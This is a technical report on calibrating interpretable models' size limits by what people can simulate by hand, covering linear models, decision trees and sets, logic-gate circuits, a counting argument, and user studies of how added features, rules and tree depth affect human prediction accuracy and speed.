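# Setting model size limits by what a person can simulate

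## What does it mean to set a model's size by what a person can simulate?

A machine-learning model is a procedure, fitted to data, that turns an input such as a loan application into an output such as "approve" or "refuse". Interpretability researchers study how well people can understand such procedures, and they use "interpretable" to mean several properties. One of the more concrete is simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output for a given input in reasonable time.

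Requiring a model to be simulatable limits how large it can be. Designers who want a readable model often impose a component constraint, which requires each part to be simple but allows any number of parts. A person who can follow any one part may still get lost in the whole. A size budget therefore limits the number of parts, such as features, rules or logic gates, and a depth budget limits how many steps must follow one after another. Calibration means setting these limits from measured human performance instead of by convention. The limits are set for an auditor, who must check a model's decisions or its behaviour as a whole.

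### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an essay on readable models, uses one to price cars. The base price is $3,000. An electric motor adds $2,000, a diesel engine subtracts $1,000 and red paint adds $50. Each point of fuel economy adds $100, and each year on the market subtracts $450. A red electric car with an economy rating of 5 and four years on the market is priced at 3,000 + 2,000 + 50 + 500 − 1,800 = $3,750.

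A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an answer. A small tree for loans might first test whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If so, it tests whether the deposit exceeds 20 percent. If not, it tests whether income exceeds $25,000. Passing the second test means approval, and failing it means refusal. An applicant with no missed payments, an income of $31,000 and a 5 percent deposit goes from the first test (the root) to the income test and is approved without a check of the deposit. The whole tree has three tests and four final answers (leaves), but this applicant's path has a length of two because it includes only two tests.

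A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules, usually with a default answer for inputs that match none of them. Two rules, with refusal as the default, reproduce the loan tree: approve if there is no missed payment and income exceeds $25,000, and approve if there is a missed payment and the deposit exceeds 20 percent.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

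### Lipton's definition

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. In practice, this means a person can take the input and the model's parameters (its fitted numbers) and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time.

Lipton noticed that this covers both the size of a model and the work of running one input through it, and that a decision tree's size may grow much faster than that work. A tree in which every path has twenty tests has 2^20 leaves, a little over a million, yet any one applicant passes through only twenty tests. A neural network with three inputs, two units in the middle and one output contains eleven fitted numbers, and running it takes eighteen steps: eight multiplications, eight additions and two checks for negative sums. The tree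 and the network take a reader about the same number of steps on a single input, though the network fits on an index card and the tree would fill a shelf of books. Lipton therefore concluded that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many inputs.

People still sort models by type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods and listed decision trees under simulatability and linear models under part-by-part transparency. These labels are defensible as descriptions of what each method is mainly good for, but they can't replace a size limit, because a tree is simulatable only while it is small.

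The weak point in the definition is the word "reasonable". Lipton granted that it is subjective but argued that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is little help in setting a budget, since ten operations and ten thousand are only three orders of magnitude apart. There is also no agreed way to measure how well a person simulates a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and cited earlier work that used the distance between a person's estimate and a linear model's actual output. Someone whose estimates of the car prices are always off by $50 would do well on the distance measure but could fail every question that asks for the exact price.

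### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into experimental tasks. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The explanation can be the model itself. In counterfactual simulation, people get an explanation, an input and the output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output named by the experimenter. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the second task by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output, because this is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. In this report, counterfactual simulation includes both versions.

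The loan tree shows why the tasks may differ in difficulty. Forward simulation for the applicant above needs two tests. Finding every change to a single input that would turn the approval into a refusal requires trying each input in turn. A lower income would lead to a refusal, and so would a missed payment, since the applicant would then face the deposit test and fail it. A different deposit would change nothing. Working this out uses all three tests in the tree, so counterfactual questions draw on more of the model than a single prediction does.

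A person can sometimes predict a model's outputs without following any of its calculations. Nobody memorizes the hundreds of billions of weights in a large language model, as *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026) notes, but a person who knows that a network's task is to tell dogs from cats can predict most of its answers. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so that people could not score well simply by giving the true answer. Prediction from knowledge of the task puts no limit on a model's size, and it is likely to fail on the inputs where the model departs from what people expect, which are the ones an auditor is looking for. Lipton's version does limit size, because it requires the person to do every calculation and a model can be too large for that.

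The meaning of "simulatability" has since shifted further. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes recent work that replaces human subjects with language models because user studies are hard to scale. This may be useful for comparing explanations, but a language model's success is weak evidence of how many steps a person can manage.

### Why simple parts are not enough

Lipton calls a model decomposable when each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A component constraint requires roughly this, which several surveys have pointed out is not enough for simulatability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds the requirement that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model that fails because it has a very large number of rules, even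 though each is simple. A single rule can also be too long. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but beyond anyone's ability to process.

A circuit can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is simple. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 0 if both are 1, and otherwise it outputs 1. Suppose four of these gates are connected. Gate A takes the inputs x and y, gate B takes x and the output of A, gate C takes y and the output of A, and gate D takes the outputs of B and C. With x = 1 and y = 0, A outputs 1, B outputs 0, C outputs 1 and D outputs 1. Working through the other three cases shows that the circuit outputs 1 exactly when x and y differ. Few readers would see that from the wiring, even though the circuit has only four gates.

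Adding gates increases the number of functions a designer can build, without limit. One NAND gate with both inputs tied together makes NOT, two gates make AND and three make OR. With those, a designer can build any Boolean function, meaning any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of yes-no inputs. One method is to list every combination for which the answer should be 1, build an AND for each, and join them all with OR. *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) gives an upper bound for this method of n·2^(n+1) gates for n inputs, which is 20,480 for ten inputs, and at most three times as many if every gate is a NAND. Requiring every part to be a NAND gate is therefore about as strict as a component constraint can get, yet it excludes no Boolean function.

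Engineers now build such models, mostly for speed. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic gate network as one in which training picks one of the sixteen possible two-input logic functions for each unit. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reports a network of 61 million gates that sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 86.29% accuracy. A person who checked one gate a second without stopping would need nearly two years to go through them all once.

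Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) explicitly aimed for readability in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*. They converted two small language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT, into circuits whose every unit is a yes-no feature of the text, and they argue that this reduces interpretation from millions of weights to a set of rules. That seems right for any single rule, but the circuit replaces every block of the network, and each block has several attention heads, the components that select which other words to read. In one version, each head's tables for scoring pairs of words hold a few hundred entries, not counting the rules. A reader who can follow each rule would still have to work through all the tables and rules to follow the whole circuit.

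### What a size budget rules out

A limit on the number of gates, unlike a limit on their kind, restricts what the whole circuit can compute. The proof is a counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon.

A designer specifies a circuit with n yes-no inputs and s two-input gates by choosing each gate's type and where its two inputs come from. A gate's truth table has four rows, each with output 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 types. Each of the gate's inputs comes from one of the n original inputs or one of the s gates, which allows at most (n+s)^2 pairs. There are therefore at most 16(n+s)^2 ways to specify a gate and, taking the last gate as the output, at most (16(n+s)^2)^s ways to specify the circuit. By comparison, there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, because each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n input combinations.

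With ten inputs and thirty gates, the bound is (16 × 40^2)^30 = 25,600^30, or about 2^439. There are 2^1024 functions of ten inputs, so circuits with thirty gates can compute at most one in 2^585 of them. The bound overcounts, since it includes circuits that loop back on themselves and counts a circuit again for each way of numbering its gates. Beame divides out the renumbering, which would reduce the bound to about 2^337. Without that correction, the bound still excludes all but about one function in two thousand at 62 gates, but at 63 it exceeds 2^1024 and no longer excludes any.

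The argument shows that a size budget, unlike the NAND rule alone, restricts which functions a model can compute. It does not show that a small model must be inaccurate, because most of the functions that a budget rules out are patternless tables that nobody would want as a model.

### Which quantity to limit

A budget can apply to at least five quantities, and they do not move together. The small models above differ on all of them, on the assumption that the reader has the inputs and the model on paper:

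| Quantity | Loan tree | Car-price formula | Four-NAND circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Total parts | 3 tests, 4 leaves | 6 fitted numbers | 4 gates |
| Steps on one input (operation count) | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Depth (steps that must wait for one another) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Intermediate results held at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The formula's depth is only four because several people could do the multiplications at the same time and add the results in pairs. A reader working alone and keeping a running total does all ten steps in sequence.

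Several of these limits are weak on their own. A model limited to ten yes-no inputs can still compute any of the 2^1024 functions of those inputs. Limiting a decision tree's paths to ten tests excludes none of these functions either, because a tree that tests every input can give each of the 1,024 combinations its own leaf. A limit on intermediate results also excludes nothing if it allows at least two, because a reader can work down a list of the combinations that give a yes and remember only whether the current one still matches and whether an earlier one did. A depth limit excludes more functions, but only if each gate has few inputs. At most 31 two-input gates can contribute to an output at depth five, whereas gates that accept any number of inputs can compute every Boolean function in three layers.

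An auditor of the whole model needs a limit on total size, while someone checking a single decision needs a limit on steps per input. What counts as a part is not obvious. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* points out that a sum of one-test trees stays fairly readable however many trees it has, because all the trees that test the same feature merge into one graph of that feature's effect. A hundred trees of depth three do not merge this way, because their features modify one another's effects. A fair count would therefore treat each merged graph as one part.

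Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, and they suggest that combining raw units into a new one can reduce how much a person must process at one time. They also expect experts and lay people to have different chunks, and some users to have hours to spend on an explanation while others have only moments. If so, the same model could be small enough for one auditor to simulate but too large for another.

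These results don't determine a specific size limit. The counting argument depends only on the number of gates, not on how hard they are to simulate. A chain of nine AND gates checks whether ten inputs are all 1, which anyone can see at a glance, while nine gates of mixed types may take real work. The argument also rules out almost all functions even for circuits that would take a person hours to simulate. *Lower bounds for Circuits and Turing Machines* (Rao, 2024) shows that circuits of 2^n/4n gates can compute at most one in 2^(2^(n−2)) of the functions of n inputs. For twenty inputs, that is about 13,000 gates, which would take more than three and a half hours to simulate once at one gate per second. The mathematics also gives no natural stopping place as circuits grow, because Beame shows that tripling the permitted size always admits new functions until the size nears 2^n/n. The limit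 has to come from measurements of how much people can simulate.

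## How does the number of features change how well people predict a linear model?

Linear models are a convenient starting point because the work of running one by hand is easy to count. Each feature (input) adds one multiplication and one addition, so a model with k features and a base amount takes 2k steps. User studies can measure how much worse people's predictions get as k rises.

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments with 3,800 people in total, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting data.

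### The apartment experiments

US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Some had help from a linear model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the square footage. Others had a model with eight, which added bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and to a school. For each model size, about half the people saw the model's coefficients (its fixed weights) and the rest saw only its outputs (a black box). A fifth group had no model.

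Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and on typical apartments all four groups with a model saw the same predictions. To match the predictions, the researchers fitted the two-feature model first, then kept its coefficients in the eight-feature model and fitted only the six new ones. They then chose typical apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between these groups on these apartments must therefore come from how the researchers presented the model, not from its predictions.

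In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, seeing each one's real price and, if they had a model, the model's prediction. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, people with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and estimated the selling price themselves. Their simulation error is the absolute difference between their guess and the model's prediction.

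### One prediction by hand

The table shows the calculation for one of the test apartments. The two-feature model uses only the first three rows, and the eight-feature model uses all of them.

| Term | Value × coefficient | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 × $350,000 | +$700,000 | $700,000 |
| Square feet | 1,240 × $1,000 | +$1,240,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Fixed adjustment | | −$260,000 | $1,680,000 |
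| Bedrooms | 2 × $90,000 | +$180,000 | $1,860,000 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 × −$25,000 | −$112,500 | $1,747,500 |
| Days on the market | 14 × −$200 | −$2,800 | $1,744,700 |
| Monthly fee in dollars | 906 × −$110 | −$99,660 | $1,645,040 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.178 × $100,000 | +$17,800 | $1,662,840 |
| Miles to a school | 0.225 × $100,000 | +$22,500 | $1,685,340 |

The two-feature model takes four steps (two multiplications and two additions or subtractions). The eight-feature model takes sixteen steps (eight of each). Both answers round to $1.7 million.

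The twelve extra steps are also harder than the first four. Multiplying square feet by 1,000 only adds three zeros, while most people would need paper for 906 × 110. Three of the six added coefficients are negative, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the one for total rooms looked like an error to some participants. So the experiment changed both the number of features and the difficulty of the steps.

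The extra terms hardly affect the answer. Here they add $5,340, and across the ten typical test apartments they change the prediction by $32,000 on average and by at most about $75,000. Someone with the eight-feature model who used only bathrooms, square feet and the adjustment would have been right to the nearest $100,000 every time. If they had also included bedrooms and stopped there, they would have been about $175,000 too high on the apartment above.

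### How far off people were

The 2021 version of the paper gives each group's average simulation error on the ten typical apartments. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, to check whether New York's high prices had confused people.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $20,000 |
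| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |

The average selling price in the first experiment was $1.2 million. People who could see the coefficients were off by about 11% of that price with two features and 22% with eight. Seeing the coefficients reduced the error by $74,000 with two features but increased it by $22,000 with eight.

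The researchers had predicted that the visible two-feature model would be the easiest to simulate. They noticed that the visible eight-feature model was the hardest only after seeing the data, and they tested it against the other three groups combined, including the very accurate two-feature group. The eight-feature black box is a closer comparison. Based on the published tests, the $22,000 gap is about two standard errors in the first experiment, and the matching gap in the second is about three. This is fairly good evidence that seeing the eight coefficients made people worse at predicting the model.

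These errors understate how accurately a person can predict the model. Anyone who did the two-feature sum correctly would have been within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, but the average error was $132,000, so many people must have estimated or made large mistakes. They earned a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy. An auditor with paper and a reason to be careful would probably do better at both model sizes.

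The experiments did not record how people reached their guesses, so the cause of the high error with eight visible coefficients is uncertain. People with a black box could only guess from the examples they had seen. People who saw eight coefficients may have started the sum and dropped some terms, which can produce a larger error than guessing from examples.

Two coefficients seem to be few enough to remember. In a small side trial, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions than the other groups' were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this group had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments.

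### Following the model and correcting its mistakes

People who could simulate the model better did not follow it more closely. Following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On typical apartments, the two-feature model was off by about $178,000 on average, people who had a model by $232,000 to $248,000, and people without one by $331,000. In the first experiment, people's final estimates differed from the model's prediction by an average of $155,000 with the visible two-feature model and $151,000 with the eight-feature black box, a difference chance could easily explain. The second experiment gave the same result.

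The third experiment, with 999 people, measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, a difference that could again be due to chance. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues pooled the results for both model sizes, people with visible coefficients moved further toward the model's prediction than people with black boxes. In the first experiment, however, people with visible coefficients ended up slightly further from it. Showing coefficients therefore has at most a small effect on how closely people follow a model, and the direction of that effect is unclear.

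The last test apartment was invented and had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. Because each bathroom adds $350,000, both models priced it at about $1.5 million, which was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients gave average estimates of $1.48 million (two features) and $1.38 million (eight), compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for people with black boxes. People who could see the coefficients therefore corrected less of the mistake, and the second experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers had expected them to correct more, as would anyone who wants simulatable models for audits.

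Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes that may work together. One is information overload, by which they mean a crowded display drawing attention away from the apartment, not a strain on working memory. The other is anchoring, since people who had just simulated the model accurately had a number that was too high in front of them when they gave their own estimate.

In the third experiment, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients disappeared. Participants had estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and when they made each final estimate, they saw their own first estimate instead of a simulated prediction. The result fits both explanations, because participants had already looked closely at each apartment and had a different anchor.

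The fourth experiment helped to separate them. It used only the two-feature model, and its 800 participants did not simulate the model. Half of them saw a message that marked odd apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, estimates for the 726-square-foot apartment averaged $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with a black box. With the message, both averaged $1.27 million. For an even odder apartment, with the same rooms in 350 square feet, the averages without the message were $1.03 million with visible coefficients and $0.92 million with a black box. With the message, they were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, a difference that chance could explain.

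Anchoring on a simulated prediction can't be the whole cause, because the effect appeared when nobody simulated anything. The results are good evidence that attention matters but weaker evidence of overload. The message also gave people a reason to doubt the model, and it lowered estimates in the black-box group too. The display contained only two coefficients, which is little information to cause overload. The third and fourth experiments did not measure simulation error, so they don't show whether overload is why people did so badly with eight visible coefficients.

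### A weight for every word

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested a linear model with far more features. Their bag-of-words model classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake. It has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, scales the weight of each word in a review by how frequent and distinctive the word is, and adds up the results, ignoring word order. For a review with 100 different words, the sum would take about 200 steps even if someone else did the scaling. The model is right 88% of the time and people only about 60%, so participants could not predict the model well by judging the reviews themselves.

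Each group of about 25 people worked through twenty training reviews and ten test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's verdict, saw the answer and then edited the text to make the model less confident, with its output updating as they typed. During training, one group also saw words highlighted according to their coefficients. That group guessed 54.5% of verdicts correctly, while a group that never saw the coefficients guessed 53.1%. Chance could easily explain the difference, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

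The study showed the highlights only after each guess, so it tested whether people learn to predict a model from its weights. The apartment experiments kept the coefficients on the screen, so people could calculate with them. The two studies therefore can't be combined into one curve of accuracy against number of features. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which tested highlighted inputs with an artificial classifier, found that even fully correct explanations did not ensure that people predicted the output well.

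The coefficients were more useful for editing. Participants reversed the model's verdict on 37% of reviews while the highlights were visible, compared with 8% without them. On the test reviews, which had no highlights, the rates were 16% and 15%. Arora and colleagues got a more lasting effect with the language model BERT by also showing people the twenty words that pointed most strongly to each verdict, taken from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. On test reviews, people who had seen these lists reversed 32% of verdicts, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanation, but they were no better at guessing the verdict.

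This makes sense for a model that is mostly a sum. A person needs to know only a few large weights to find one edit that works, but needs the total to predict the model's output. A short list of features can therefore be enough for the easier kind of counterfactual simulation without helping with forward simulation.

### Between two features and thousands

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tested models with 4, 8 and 12 features in *COGAM*, but measured reading time instead of prediction error. They used generalized additive models, which replace each feature's fixed weight with a curve and add up the values read from the curves. In their first study, 305 people memorized charts of a model of Boston house prices that used curves for some features and fixed weights for others.

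Each fixed weight, drawn as a bar, added 0.048 to the logarithm of reading time. The paper does not give the logarithm's base. If it is the natural logarithm, each bar added 5% to the time, and going from four bars to twelve added 47%. If the base is 10, each bar added 12%, and twelve bars took 2.4 times as long as four. In the fitted formula, every extra bar multiplies the time by the same factor, so the fit could not show a size at which reading suddenly becomes much harder.

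Curves took more time than bars. Abdul and colleagues divided each curve into stretches between its turning points and found that each stretch added 0.039. A typical curve had between three and four stretches, so it added nearly as much as three bars. A size limit for additive models should therefore depend on the shapes of the curves as well as the number of features. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, a study with 57 people, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) related properties such as the number of peaks and dips to how demanding a plot seems.

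In a second study, Abdul and colleagues compared a full additive model with a sparse linear one and a hybrid of the two. People took longest to read the full model and remembered it worst. But when they could see the charts again, they were best at saying how much the price would change if one feature changed with the full model. This may be partly because the full model was more accurate, but people could also read the answer off a curve, whereas with the linear model they had to multiply. A question about one feature of an additive model involves only that feature's curve, so the other features add no steps, and questions of this kind put little limit on the number of features.

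The form of the model also matters. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), people who could see the coefficients judged the size of such changes far better for a linearized model than for a logistic one, which uses a curve to turn its sum into a probability.

The people in both COGAM studies were also better than average at reading charts. Only 305 of the 1,318 who attempted the first study passed the screening, which included a chart-reading test. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to predict that the value of a sparse explanation depends on how much mental effort a person can put in, and a study with real users confirmed the trend. Both findings fit Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that users differ in expertise and available time.

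None of these studies measured how well people predict a linear model with three to seven features. Suppose a designer wants the largest model for which seeing the coefficients still helps people predict the output. If errors in the first apartment experiment rose in a straight line from two features to eight, both with and without visible coefficients, seeing the coefficients would stop helping between six and seven features, and the limit would be six. The limit would be two if people give up on calculating the sum as soon as they see a third coefficient, and seven if they can manage until the eighth. The data fit all three cases, so the limit could be anywhere from two features to seven, or four steps to fourteen.

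## How do larger rule sets and decision trees change people's accuracy and speed?

In a decision set or tree, unlike in a linear model, only some of the rules or branches apply to any one input. Making the model larger therefore slows readers down only if they have to search or read the added parts. Several experiments have measured how much time that takes and how many mistakes people make.

### Rules about aliens

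Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, report six experiments on decision sets, each with 150 people from Mechanical Turk. Three experiments were about aliens' meals (the recipe domain) and three about their medicines (the clinical domain). People had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

Participants saw three facts about an alien, a decision set, and a dictionary listing, for example, which foods are grains. A rule of the kind they read might be: if the alien is coughing and sleepy, it wants grains, or fruit and dairy. They then answered one of three types of question:

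- Simulation: choose a meal that would satisfy the alien. Under the rule above, a bagel would do, and so would an apple with milk.
- Verification: say whether a given meal would satisfy the alien.
- Counterfactual: say whether that answer would change if one fact were replaced, such as "sleepy" with "laughing".

The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one property at a time. In each domain, one experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10, with one rule per line) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). A second varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5). A chunk here is an intermediate concept, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. A third varied how often the alien's facts appeared in the rules.

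*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier, similar study of 600 people that used only verification questions and sets of 2, 6 or 10 lines. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly in the two studies.

| Change to the decision set | Recipe, 2019 | Clinical, 2019 | Recipe, 2018 | Clinical, 2018 |
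|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more cognitive chunk | +5.9 | +6.0 | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Chunks written out instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 | −15.3 | −11.8 |
| One more appearance of the alien's facts | +0.9 | +1.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 |

In the 2019 experiments, chance could explain the effect of repeating facts. The effect of chunks was clear in both domains.

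The 2019 paper contradicts itself about which domain showed an effect of model size on time. Its text reports significant effects of lines and output terms only in the recipe domain, but its results table shows them only in the clinical domain. A longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), gives exact p-values of 0.00001 for lines and 0.00007 for terms in the clinical domain, and 0.003 and 0.04 in the recipe domain. The researchers corrected for 66 tests, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0008, so only the clinical effects are significant.

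The table is almost certainly right. A 2018 workshop paper by Lage, Chen and colleagues, which has the same title as the technical report, covers only the recipe experiments, and its numbers match the table's recipe column. Three other statements in the 2019 text also fit the table if the domain names are swapped. The error matters little, because the slopes are similar in both domains and Narayanan and colleagues found a strong effect of lines in each.

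### Lines that people can skip

Response time rose much more slowly than rule set size. In the 2019 size experiments, the smallest sets had four output terms (two lines of two) and the largest had fifty (ten lines of five). Based on the fitted slopes, people took only 13 seconds longer on the largest sets than on the smallest in the recipe domain, and 16 seconds longer in the clinical domain. Sessions averaged 19 minutes, including a tutorial, practice and 12 to 18 questions, so a typical question took about a minute or less.

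The layout helps explain this, because the input conditions were in blue and readers could scan them for the alien's facts and ignore the outputs of rules that did not apply. In the 2019 size experiments, each input condition also appeared three times however long the set was, so extra lines did not add places where the same fact appeared. If the 2018 sets lacked this control, that may be why each extra line added more than three seconds in 2018 but about one second in 2019. The type of question may also have contributed, because the 2019 slopes average over all three types. The time per line differed by a factor of three between two similar studies by largely the same researchers, so it is not a fixed property of human readers.

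The experiments by Lage and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that designers should worry most about new concepts, then about model size, and least about repeated terms. Each new concept, or chunk, added six seconds and each line added one, but the researchers made every chunk necessary for the answer so that people could not skim for the relevant one. People could usually skip an added line, because most of the lines in a ten-line set were irrelevant to any one alien. A fairer comparison would add lines that readers must also use.

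### Named concepts slowed people down

People answered faster when repeated conditions were written out in full in each rule than when they were replaced with a defined name, by 12 to 15 seconds in 2018 and 8 to 13 seconds in 2019. The researchers had expected names to help, since defining "coughing or checking the news" once as "windy" shortens every rule that mentions it.

This is partly because each named concept needs a line for its definition. The experiments used three concepts on average, and three extra lines would take 10 or 11 seconds at the 2018 slopes, which is most of the difference, but only 3 or 4 seconds at the 2019 slopes. The rest may be time spent going back and forth between a rule and a definition, since a reader who sees "windy" has to look up what it means. Lage and colleagues similarly suggest that people may prefer one long line to two short ones.

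This doesn't rule out intermediate concepts in general, because the link between "windy" and checking the news is arbitrary and people met each definition in only a few questions. According to Lage and colleagues, Schmid and colleagues found in 2016 that intermediate concepts sometimes speed up simulation when people can recognize them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea that combining units reduces a reader's load probably applies only once the reader can use the combination without looking it up. Until then, a size budget should count each definition as an extra part.

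### Why accuracy stayed flat

In the 2019 experiments, no change to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, though the experiments were large enough to detect a big effect. If people got 90% of questions right with two lines, the published p-values are compatible with a fall to about 85% at ten lines, but not with a much larger fall.

Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told people to put accuracy before speed. Someone who finds a rule set hard can then take longer instead of making more mistakes. Their pilot studies support this explanation, as accuracy was much lower when the researchers set a time limit or asked people to answer quickly. People guessed as time ran out.

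But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Narayanan and colleagues gave participants the same instructions and accuracy fell. Each extra line reduced the share of correct answers by 1.2 percentage points in the recipe domain and 1.7 in the clinical domain. Going from two lines to ten reduced it by 9 and 14 points, respectively. (The paper describes these figures as logistic regression coefficients, but with so few answers, the p-values are possible only if the figures are changes in the share itself.) Only the clinical result remains significant after correction for the number of tests.

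Differences in who took part may explain the conflict. Both studies excluded people who failed the practice questions. In the 2018 study, these were all verification questions, and 452 of the 600 participants remained. In the 2019 study, people had two chances to pass a set of three questions, one of each type, by answering all three correctly, and only 367 of the 900 remained. Those who passed the harder screening were probably less likely to make mistakes with long rule sets.

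Excluding nearly 60% of participants also makes it harder to generalize from the slopes. Some were rushing to get their $3, but others may have tried and failed. Lage and colleagues note that the tasks were hard for lay people because they had designed them with experts in mind. The slopes therefore describe people who could already follow logical rules. These people are a reasonable stand-in for trained auditors but a poor one for, say, loan applicants who want to check a refusal.

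Longer outputs may reduce accuracy, although the effect missed the corrected significance threshold. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two domains, equivalent to a drop from 90% with two terms to about 86% with five, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone. Readers can skip a rule that doesn't apply, but they have to work through the output of the one that does, so mistakes are more likely there.

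The type of question mattered far more than the size of the rules. In the size experiments, someone who got 90% of simulation questions right would have got about 69% of counterfactual questions right in the clinical domain and 62% in the recipe domain, where guessing would score 50%. Counterfactual questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, a bigger increase than the one from lengthening the rules from two lines to ten. A likely reason is that people have to find the applicable rule for the original facts, check the meal, and then repeat both steps for the changed facts.

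### Path length and leaves in decision trees

Trees allow a cleaner separation of total size from the steps on one input.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied people's accuracy and speed with trees of 3 to 11 leaves. The trees sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds, using properties such as whether they have feathers. Of the 69 survey respondents, 52 answered all 98 questions and the other 17 answered only the first group. Each respondent saw many different trees, so the researchers could compare the same person's performance across them.

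People did four tasks that had right and wrong answers. In the classify task, which is forward simulation, they used the tree to find an animal's class. In the explain task, a form of counterfactual simulation, they said which of an animal's properties would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the tree to put it in another class. In the validate task, they checked whether a general statement about a class was consistent with the tree. In the discover task, they used the tree to find a property that was unusual within a class, such as flightlessness among birds.

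For each question, the researchers recorded the depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to reach to answer it, which in the classify task is the path length. They compared questions that differed in this depth but had trees with the same number of leaves and the same number of branches at each test. Greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18. Adding leaves had a weaker effect, and only when the question was not trivial, since a person who can answer from the top of a tree doesn't need to read the rest.

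The number of leaves mattered more in the validate and discover tasks, which require people to look at more than a single path. It mattered most when people rated whole trees. The average rating of how hard a tree was to understand had a correlation of 0.97 with its number of leaves and 0.57 with its maximum depth, though the study included only 11 trees. In a direct comparison, over 90% of respondents found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten.

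This supports setting separate budgets for the two kinds of auditor. Path length better predicts the work of checking one decision, and the number of leaves better predicts how hard the whole tree seems. But the finding about leaves rests mostly on opinions, and people who rated a tree did not have to show that they understood all of it.

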